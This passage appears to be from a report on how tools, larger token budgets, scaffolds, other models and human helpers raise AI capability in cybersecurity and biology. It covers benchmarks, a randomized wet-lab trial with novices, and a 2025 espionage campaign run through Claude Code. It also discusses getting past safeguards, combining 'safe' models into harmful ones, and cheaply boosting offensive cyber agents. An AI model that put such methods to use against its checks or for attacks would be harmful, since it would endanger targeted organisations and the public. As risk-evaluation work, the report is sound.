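History moderately supports the claim that judging a tool by itself understates its effect when the tool already does its own job well, something cheap can supply the missing step, users can try repeatedly and see the results, and opponents have not yet adapted. The missile crews in Chad and Ukraine's drone pilots fit this description. Money and equipment achieved much less than their owners hoped when the missing element was practical skill, good management or the freedom to consult other people, as it was for Aum.

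Nothing in this record justifies a standard multiplier. Suppose a regulator, after reading about successful improvisations, multiplied every stand-alone uplift by five. In the washing machine example, 0.07 would become 0.35, still well short of the 0.63 for someone with the wrench. For the handier person with the fault-code reader, 0.35 would become 1.75, which is impossible because no probability can rise by more than 1. The true uplift there was 0.075, so the stand-alone figure should have been lowered.

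## How much do tools, extra computing and other models raise test results?

Evaluators have tested AI models with and without many kinds of additions. Most of these tests measured the model's score rather than uplift.

### Gains converted into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure such additions. It reviewed more than a dozen ways of improving a model after its main training, such as connecting it to a web browser, showing it a few solved examples, or generating many answers and choosing the best. The gains are hard to compare because each technique raised scores on different tests, and five extra points in mathematics may be a bigger or smaller improvement than five in general knowledge.

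They therefore converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a developer trained a model with an amount of computing C, and would have needed a larger amount C′ to reach the improved score by training alone, the gain is C′ ÷ C. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as training with five times as much computing would have.

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. The extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Running costs varied much more. Some techniques added nothing to the cost of each answer, while one that had a second model rate 100 candidate answers made each final answer about 200 times as expensive. Even that is very little for one user compared with the cost of training a leading model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate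 that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million.

How much tools help depends on the task. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic, factual knowledge and dates, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. But Toolformer hardly improved at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

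The measure has a weakness that one of the calculations makes clear. On a mathematics test, 200 times as much training raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of checking answers raised it by 8. If equal multiples of computing always add equal numbers of points, the gain from better checking is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

If the extra training had added only 2 points, the same 8-point improvement would have had a gain of 200^(8/2), or 1.6 billion. The checking would be no more useful than before, and the number would be enormous only because training had improved the score so little. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem when one of their estimates for a hard mathematics test came out at 1.2 million. They concluded that their formula was probably not capturing how scores grow with training.

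The measure also fails when no model can do a task without tools, however much training it has had. Tools matter most in these cases, as in the washing machine example, where nobody could finish the repair without the wrench.

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on the papers that introduced the techniques and ran no experiments of their own. The researchers who wrote those papers had reasons to choose tests on which their techniques did well. Some of the larger models in the comparisons were also undertrained for their size, which made the techniques look better. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with newer models, it was smaller. They expected diminishing returns from combining several techniques but had too little data to check.

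The fivefold figure therefore roughly summarizes how much additions helped models up to 2023. It is not a suitable multiplier for a 2026 score, because developers have since built several of these techniques into the models they release.

### Longer attempts at cybersecurity tasks

The simplest addition to a current model is more computing during the task. AISI and Irregular tested its effect in March 2026 by running part of their private cyber test sets on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and in each turn the model takes an action and receives the result. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so both organisations used software that condensed its earlier work.

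The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Until recently, larger budgets had rarely changed such results, because models failed to stay on task or recover from mistakes. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

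AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, the success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. An evaluator who has to run dozens of tasks several times each would soon find this too expensive, but a person with a single goal might not.

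The best way to use a token budget also depends on how successes are spread across tasks, which an average success rate doesn't show. A rate of 5% could mean that the model has a 1-in-20 chance at every task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one attempt that is 25 times as long. In the first case, they would give a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 30% from the long attempt. In the second case, they would still solve only 5% of the tasks. AISI's models solved some tasks only late in long attempts, which suggests that some hard tasks are closer to the second case, so repeating a short test would miss them.

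AISI and Irregular made enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to determine the exact rates. They tested only cybersecurity tasks, and they could not say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolding.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, a simulated company network with 32 steps and a simulated industrial control system with seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, which makes it more relevant to uplift than most score improvements, because beginners can buy extra tokens as easily as experts.

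Even with extra tokens, the most recent models in the study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps on the industrial range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview later completed this range in three of ten attempts. Both ranges are small networks without active defences, and the model starts with access to them, so the results don't show how well models with the same token budgets would do in a real attack.

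### Seven benchmarks under similar conditions

In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested whether larger budgets also help outside cybersecurity. In the main experiment, they gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple scaffold and tasks from five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit many answers during each attempt. In five attempts, the system reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The researchers added existing results from two cyber tests, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models.

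They then compared the scores at each public benchmark's usual budget with the scores at a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
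| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's summary of the study gives a much higher figure, about 25% for the two software benchmarks, because it measures gains from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped there would miss a substantial part of what the models could do, but would miss very little by stopping at the top of the usual range. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results for these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget, so readers often cannot tell where the evaluator stopped.

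The medical result has a different explanation, since the budget rose 625-fold and every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code it has written, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. That is plausible, but the models may also have lacked the medical knowledge, or the automatic grader may have failed to reward better answers. McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, and a different one might have produced better results with the same number of tokens. The mathematics result is also uncertain, because it is based on 12 problems and some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

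Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five public benchmarks, from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. HealthBench scores rose by about 14 points, although longer attempts had barely changed them.

These gains come from counting the best answer in each attempt, which assumes that somebody can recognize it. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A doctor reading all the answers might pick out the good one, but many patients could not. The best-answer score is therefore a reasonable guide to what an expert could get from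 the model, but it overestimates what a novice could get.

A cheap way of selecting answers might close some of that gap. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the lost performance on some of the benchmarks. Such a selector would complement the model for a user who cannot judge the answers, but would mostly save time for an expert.

### Longer tasks and a faster trend

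Token budgets also affect estimates of how quickly AI is improving. Evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. AISI uses 80% reliability. To measure task length, it timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its cyber set and used experts' estimates for the rest.

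Agents need far more tokens for tasks that take people longer. According to AISI, a task that takes a person one minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task requires millions and a week-long task requires billions, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14 hours. One recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to four hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

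AISI had estimated in February 2026 that, at the lower limit, time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold a year. AISI does not give the 17-fold figure, and its two estimates cover different periods, but the calculation shows how much the choice of budget could change a forecast of when models will cross a threshold.

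The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the task set earlier in 2026, the longest task was 12 hours and only six were eight hours or longer, so 14 hours is probably an extrapolation. Mythos Preview completed all six every time with only 2.5 million tokens, so extra tokens could not raise its score on them. A test set that is too easy can therefore also hide how much tools, extra computing or other models help.

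AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit even though it knows that the limit understates what models can do. The limit makes old and new models comparable, and without it the strongest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but results obtained under it are a poor basis for ruling out danger.

### Eight GPU-hours and an older open model

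Besides letting a model work longer, a user can change how it works. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what someone could achieve with an open-weight model and a very small budget in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an older model by 2026, security puzzles from a competition for high school students. They allowed no help from human experts or a stronger model.

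Researchers raised a model's score by more than 40% relative to the baseline with eight hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip. The computing cost less than $36. The baseline was 58% in a single attempt, so the improved score was at least 81%, or about eight more of the 36 test puzzles. The researchers studied five kinds of improvement: repeated sampling, more rounds of interaction, iterative prompt refinement, self-training and iterative workflow refinement.

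Some developers already include part of this gain in their results. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each task when testing o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 when testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But refining the prompt raised results more than repeated attempts alone, so a developer who only repeated the test would still have underestimated what a user could achieve.

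Each further attempt or round of interaction helped less than the one before. For example, suppose half the puzzles in a set are easy, with a 0.8 chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.05 chance. The model solves 42.5% of the puzzles on average with one attempt at each, 61% with five, 70% with ten and 82% with 20. The first four extra attempts add about 19 points, while the last ten add only 12, because by then the model has solved nearly all the easy puzzles and usually fails at the hard ones. Real models can also get stuck repeating the same action, in which case more rounds add nothing.

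Wei and colleagues found that the possible gains also depend on whether a task can be retried from the same point. A puzzle stored on the user's own computer is the same after 100 failures, but an online account may lock after a few wrong passwords, and its owner may notice the attempts. If failure changes the situation, the user has to improve the model beforehand and then succeed the first time. This preparation takes more computing, so a small budget produces less improvement.

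The study is good evidence that spending small sums can matter, but it used only 36 school-level puzzles, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for a current model on harder work. A model that already solves 95% of a set can barely improve on it, and a model that lacks the necessary skill may gain nothing from more attempts.

The addition can also be another AI model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that pairs of models completed harmful tasks that neither model completed alone. Separate tests could give both models low but accurate scores. Nearly all of the danger would then be in the complementarity term C, which no test of a single model can measure.

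### Cases where additions help little or do harm

The evidence on software is mixed. In March 2026, AISI noted that results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, suggested that some software tasks might not keep benefiting from very large computing budgets. The tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro is consistent with this. But AISI also cites a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress that earlier models could not on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A project's length may therefore matter more than whether it involves software.

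A better scaffold can largely substitute for extra time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on a version of TerminalBench. With the standard time limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limits by a factor of up to 32, which suggests that Codex mainly made the models faster. Adding together the gains from better scaffolding and more time would therefore overstate what a user gets from both. The smaller open models in the study also solved more tasks with more time, but levelled off at a lower score.

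Even within cybersecurity, extra spending does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs to calculate what scores would have been under lower spending limits. On Cybench, a set of offensive security puzzles, success rose with spending, though unevenly. On a defensive benchmark, spending more and using tools more did not meaningfully improve scores, and the highest-scoring model cost less to run than some others. One defensive benchmark is too little evidence to conclude that cheap computing generally helps attackers more than defenders.

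Training can also affect whether a model benefits from a larger token budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes small models that researchers trained to solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. One of them scored 34.8 points higher than the original model with 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower with 64,000. It had learned to give short answers, and used about 5,000 tokens on average when allowed 64,000, while the original used about 27,000. An evaluator who tested both models only with 4,000 tokens would have misjudged which was more capable with 64,000.

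AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. Someone who can choose between several models can therefore do better than any single model's average suggests. A developer also cannot assume that a new model is safe on a particular task just because an older model with a lower overall score failed at it.

### What falling prices do to a test result

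A test score that costs too much for most people to reach today may be cheap to reach in a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

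The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. Capability thresholds mainly concern these new levels of performance.

The estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracked five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, starting in 2023. None of these benchmarks measures cybersecurity or laboratory work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that earlier estimates ranged from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

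Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the prices companies post for using their models and found much slower declines. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the savings on each token.

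These estimates lead to very different predictions. Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain result costs $130 today.

| What the price covers | Estimated yearly fall | Cost after one year |
|---|---|---|
| A newly reached score (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | About $1.70 |
| A given score, on average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $10 |
| A score first reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | About $28 |
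| AI services, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | About $63 |
| The same model (Zhu) | About 10% | About $118 |
| A completed task (Zhu) | None | $130 |

The estimates differ partly because they reflect different buying behavior. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a score, as a careful buyer might. Zhu's figure for completed tasks reflects the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. Someone seeking one particular result at the lowest cost is closer to the buyer in Epoch AI's calculation, if benchmark questions represent the work well. The cost of long tasks with many retries may not follow the same trend.

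The price of the same model falls slowly, which suggests that most of the savings come from switching to newer models. People with a fixed budget can do more each year, so a result that was out of their reach when a developer tested its model may later come within it. But if they get that result from another company's model, the developer's model adds less to what they could do anyway, so its marginal risk can fall even as the total danger rises.

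Prices matter little for most of the tests AISI ran, because almost anyone could already afford $10 or $60 for an attempt. They matter more for very long tasks. At AISI's maximum of $60 for 50 million tokens, an attempt with a billion tokens would cost $1,200. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the same attempt would then cost about $92, but an evaluator who had stopped at 50 million tokens would not know what a model could do with the other 950 million.

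## What do biology studies show about models combined with tools and people?

Biological work often needs things that a larger token budget cannot supply, mainly specialised software and people to carry out experiments. Researchers have tested AI models with each, but seldom with both in the same study.

### Agents that use biological tools

Biological tools are programs for analysing or designing biological molecules, and many of the newest are themselves AI models. Using them takes expertise, because someone has to choose a program that suits the problem, format the data, run the program and interpret results that are not in ordinary language. An AI agent could do much of this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026, therefore warns that agents and biological tools together may create risks that neither creates "to the same degree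 in isolation".

The Forum expects the combination to affect beginners and experts differently. Beginners could use tools that are now too difficult for them, which would lower the barrier to entry. Experts could run more tools and try more designs, which might raise the ceiling of harm, the worst outcome a skilled group could cause.

The agent and the program are strong complements for a beginner who cannot run the program unaided, but an expert who can already run it gains less from the agent. The Forum bases its argument on experts' views and other people's research, not its own experiments.

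In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested an early part of this process, choosing a tool. They gave seven leading models a web browser and asked which tool would suit a particular job. Many scored at or near 80% when the question described what the tool had to do. All seven did worse when the question was part of a research scenario and they first had to work out what kind of tool the project needed.

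Some of the low scores reflect refusals. Closed models often declined to answer, or a filter stopped them, especially on the scenario questions. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right. Its score is 45%, but it was right on 75% of the questions it answered. The 45% describes the model with its safeguards working, and the 75% is closer to what someone could get from it after defeating them. Refusals do not explain the whole drop on the scenario questions, because models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse on them.

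Lee and colleagues then had the agents run two biological tools on simple exercises. The agents could run both, but most could not do so every time, often because of ordinary mistakes such as mishandling data. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. On one exercise, many models appeared to do worse with more detail, probably because it was unrelated to their mistakes. Even a user who knows a lot of biology may therefore find it hard to predict what instructions an agent needs.

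Unreliable agents can still be useful to an expert who can repeat the work and recognise a good result. A beginner often cannot tell which result is good, and an experiment may be the only real way to check a new design.

The RAND study had no human participants, so it measured what agents and tools can do together, not how much the agents add for a person who already has the tools. Its exercises were also much simpler than a real project, which makes the agents look more useful than they would be in practice. Refusals and general-purpose scaffolding make them look less useful. The results are good evidence that agents can begin to use these tools, but weak evidence about how likely anyone is to finish a project with them.

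Other assessments describe a similar stage of development. *2025 in Review*, from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, reports that agents could use design tools effectively but were inconsistent in applying their knowledge across multi-step projects. Experts consulted in spring 2026 by NTI, a security organisation, saw continued refinement rather than fundamental change (NTI, 2026). Biological models still struggled with cases unlike their training data, and specialised tools still beat large general ones on specific tasks. A general model is therefore unlikely to match every specialised program by itself, which is a reason to test agents with tools attached.

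### Agents that change the tools

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (GovAI, April 2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argued that agents that write code could help people use biological tools, alter them or build new ones. Analysts had tended to assess language models and biological tools separately, treating language models as a help to novices and biological tools as a help to experts. That division makes less sense if a novice can use a language model to adapt a biological tool.

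One of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, altered a public tool over a weekend with an agent's help. The exercise had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed. The engineer could also draw on other researchers' published code, and the change in the tool's performance was not statistically significant on held-out test cases. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from the altered tool is most likely low, because better ones were already public. If so, the marginal risk is small even if the agent did most of the work on it.

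They are also unsure how much programming matters, because the bottleneck may be data. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The data behind it took decades of scientific work and cost about $12 billion. An agent that did all the programming for free would save very little of that total. When the data are already public, though, programming may be most of the remaining cost.

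More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological AI models for safety before release, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers have done so for fewer than 2.5% of releases. A company that wants to test its agent in combination with one of these models will therefore usually have no earlier assessment of the model to start from.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested the human part of the combination. It ran over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on a preliminary task, three core tasks and a separate later task. All five tasks were harmless, but together they imitated parts of a longer process that could be misused.

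The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try each task as often as they liked. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. One group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including new ones as they came out, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

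| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Preliminary task | 63 of 77 | 59 of 76 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| First core task | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Second core task | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Third core task | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
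| Later task | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The interval for the main measure runs from a cut of about three quarters to an increase of about 2.6 times, so the results are reasonably compatible with models having helped, harmed or made no difference. A fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth worrying about, lies well outside that range. Ten extra successes per 100 people also lies well outside the interval for the difference, which runs from 9.9 fewer to 6.9 more. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than its nine successes might suggest, at least for novices working under these conditions with mid-2025 models.

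The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were around 6% in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, which ran the trial, explains that the team deliberately made conditions very hard. Hard conditions guard against overstating what novices can do, but they also leave few successes to compare.

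The secondary results are more favourable to the models. On the first core task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% compared with 62.5%. People with models also completed this task about six days sooner. One significant result among several deserves some caution, because Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tests. Even if models had no effect, five independent tests at the usual 5% standard would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time.

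They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. This analysis suggests that a person with AI models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains could build up over a long project. If each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, finishing all three would become about 2.9 times as likely. The main result shows no sign of such a build-up, but the tasks were not independent, since the same people tended to do well on several and one task was open only to those who had completed another.

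People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. For someone with more than eight weeks, that lead might eventually mean finishing, or it might only mean reaching the same obstacle sooner.

### What the two groups had to work with

Both groups had internet access, and both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show how to do something by hand, so they may have partly substituted for the models' advice. If the trial had not given both groups internet access, it would probably have overstated how much the models added.

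Several conditions probably made the measured uplift larger than most novices would get. Participants with models had a fully equipped laboratory, training in using the models, and no safety classifiers to block the answers. Nobody had to buy materials or hide what they were doing.

Other conditions could have made the uplift smaller. The models had no scaffolding built for the task, and participants had only eight weeks to learn to use them well. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photo of a failed experiment might have helped the model explain the failure. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or the effect of models with further tools built on top. Participants also had no helpers, who could have raised or lowered the uplift depending on which steps they took on. A larger group could have run into the organisational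 problems that held back Aum Shinrikyo.

In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, adds that other companies may take months to develop tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that starts as soon as the model comes out would miss those tools. Trials also take so long that the models they test may be out of date by the end. This trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti still thinks it points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but he also thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate the real-world effect.

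Even a large effect in a laboratory would not increase harm proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This judgement makes sense if laboratory work is one of several bottlenecks, or if novices account for only part of the risk.

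### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were just not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

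The analysis focused on the second core task, in which participants had to choose an approach at the computer before doing anything by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and, by the trial's count, 56 of those chose correctly, but only 12 succeeded. It looked as if nearly everyone had known what to use and most had then failed at the practical work.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the right combination with an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked.

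| Where the 77 people with models ended up | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Requested materials but had no workable approach | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable approach but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the practical work. The recount has the same 12 successes among only 29 people (41%), which makes the practical step look about half as difficult.

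The 41% is not an estimate of what would have happened if everyone had received good advice, because nobody assigned the workable approach at random. The 29 people who used it may have asked better questions, noticed mistakes in the answers or worked more carefully, and any of these could have helped them in the practical work too. The other 31 might have done much worse even with the right approach. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore write only that the success rate "could be as high as 41%". The figure could also be too low, because the recount uses each person's last attempt and so includes anyone who found a workable approach too late to finish.

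Better advice could have produced a substantial uplift or almost none, depending on a success rate that the trial did not measure. If the other 31 people had received the right approach and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77 (32%). If only 10% had succeeded, there would have been about three more, for a total of 15 (19%). In the group with the internet alone, 14 of 76 people (18%) completed the same task.

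Both explanations have some support. In the recount, more people went wrong at the computer (31) than failed with a workable approach (17), so missing hands-on skill cannot explain most of the failures on this task. Yet 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, despite a good laboratory and unlimited attempts. People without models, who got no bad advice from them, did not do clearly better. On this task, the models' mistakes seem to have offset whatever help they gave, so people did about as well as they would have by searching the internet.

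For capability thresholds, it matters which obstacle was larger, because bad advice is much easier to fix. People choose an approach entirely on a computer, so a newer model or a specialised program can improve that choice without the user becoming more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is a reasonable prediction for this task, though people who got past it would still have had to complete the third core task, at which only 14 of the 77 succeeded.

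### From a written plan to a finished experiment

Studies that assess only written plans have found much larger effects. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which people without specialist training wrote plans for a difficult laboratory procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high (interval 2.8 to 7.9) for people with AI models as for people with the internet alone. In the Active Site trial, the odds of completing all three core tasks were about 0.8 times as high with models as without.

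AISI scores plans on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the plan lacks at least one essential component. It has confirmed in a laboratory that some of the plans work. This makes the scores more credible as a measure of plans, but, as CSIS points out, the result concerns writing rather than production, so it doesn't show that the people who wrote the plans could have carried them out. The comparison group used the internet, which is a fair baseline, but neither group needed equipment or practical skill. The study may therefore measure planning accurately but greatly overestimate what the same people could achieve in practice.

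An odds ratio can also make a change seem larger than it is. If 10% of people write a feasible plan without a model, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the share to 34%, which is 3.4 times as many people. If 50% do so without a model, the share rises to 82%, or 1.6 times as many.

The two studies need not conflict. Suppose that models raise the share of people with a feasible plan from 10% to 34%, and that 5% of people with a feasible plan can carry it out. The share who finish then rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. A trial with 76 people in each group would average less than one success without models and about one with them, a difference too small to detect. If 41% could carry out the plan, as in the most optimistic reading of the recount, there would be about three successes without models and 11 with them. The value of better plans therefore depends heavily on the share of people who can carry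 them out, even though models don't change that share in this example.

AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between model use and success on their first core task. Neither group randomly assigned how much each person used the model, so a positive relationship could mean that keen people both ask more questions and work harder. AISI intends to publish more of these results, which may show whether its novices did better than they would have without a model.

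### The value of a short hint

Experienced researchers also have to decide what to try next, and this is harder for models than answering questions. AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written questions about experiments that had gone wrong. But *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records of 20 real projects and asked for the next step, and the best two met only about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right experiment to do next.

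The benchmark comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and is small, with one attempt per task. It also marks agents against what the laboratory actually decided, so it could underrate agents that make different but equally sensible choices. Tests that use tidier material may overrate agents. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) notes that existing benchmarks rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers, and may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

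Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints could show that an agent had knowledge it had failed to use. An experienced colleague could give such hints with very little effort, and so could be a strong complement to the agent. A novice working alone would not know which hint to give, so the agent's lower score without hints may be about right for that person.

The hints came from people who already knew what the laboratory had decided, so they probably helped more than a colleague's guesses would. Measuring the effect properly would require a trial in which experienced people all have the same biological tools but only some have an agent. None of these studies made that comparison, although it is the most important one for setting a threshold for well-funded teams. Righetti expects such trials to be harder to run than the one with novices, because experts are harder to recruit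 and success is harder to define when the work is new.

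## What have real cyberattacks shown about AI combined with ordinary tools?

Attackers have been combining AI models with ordinary security software since at least 2025. Accounts of these attacks provide a rough check on laboratory scores, which mostly come from tests on small, undefended networks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state backed the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

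The group relied overwhelmingly on free, well-known open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks. It did its own engineering mostly to connect those programs to the model, so that several copies of the model could run them at once and resume work days later.

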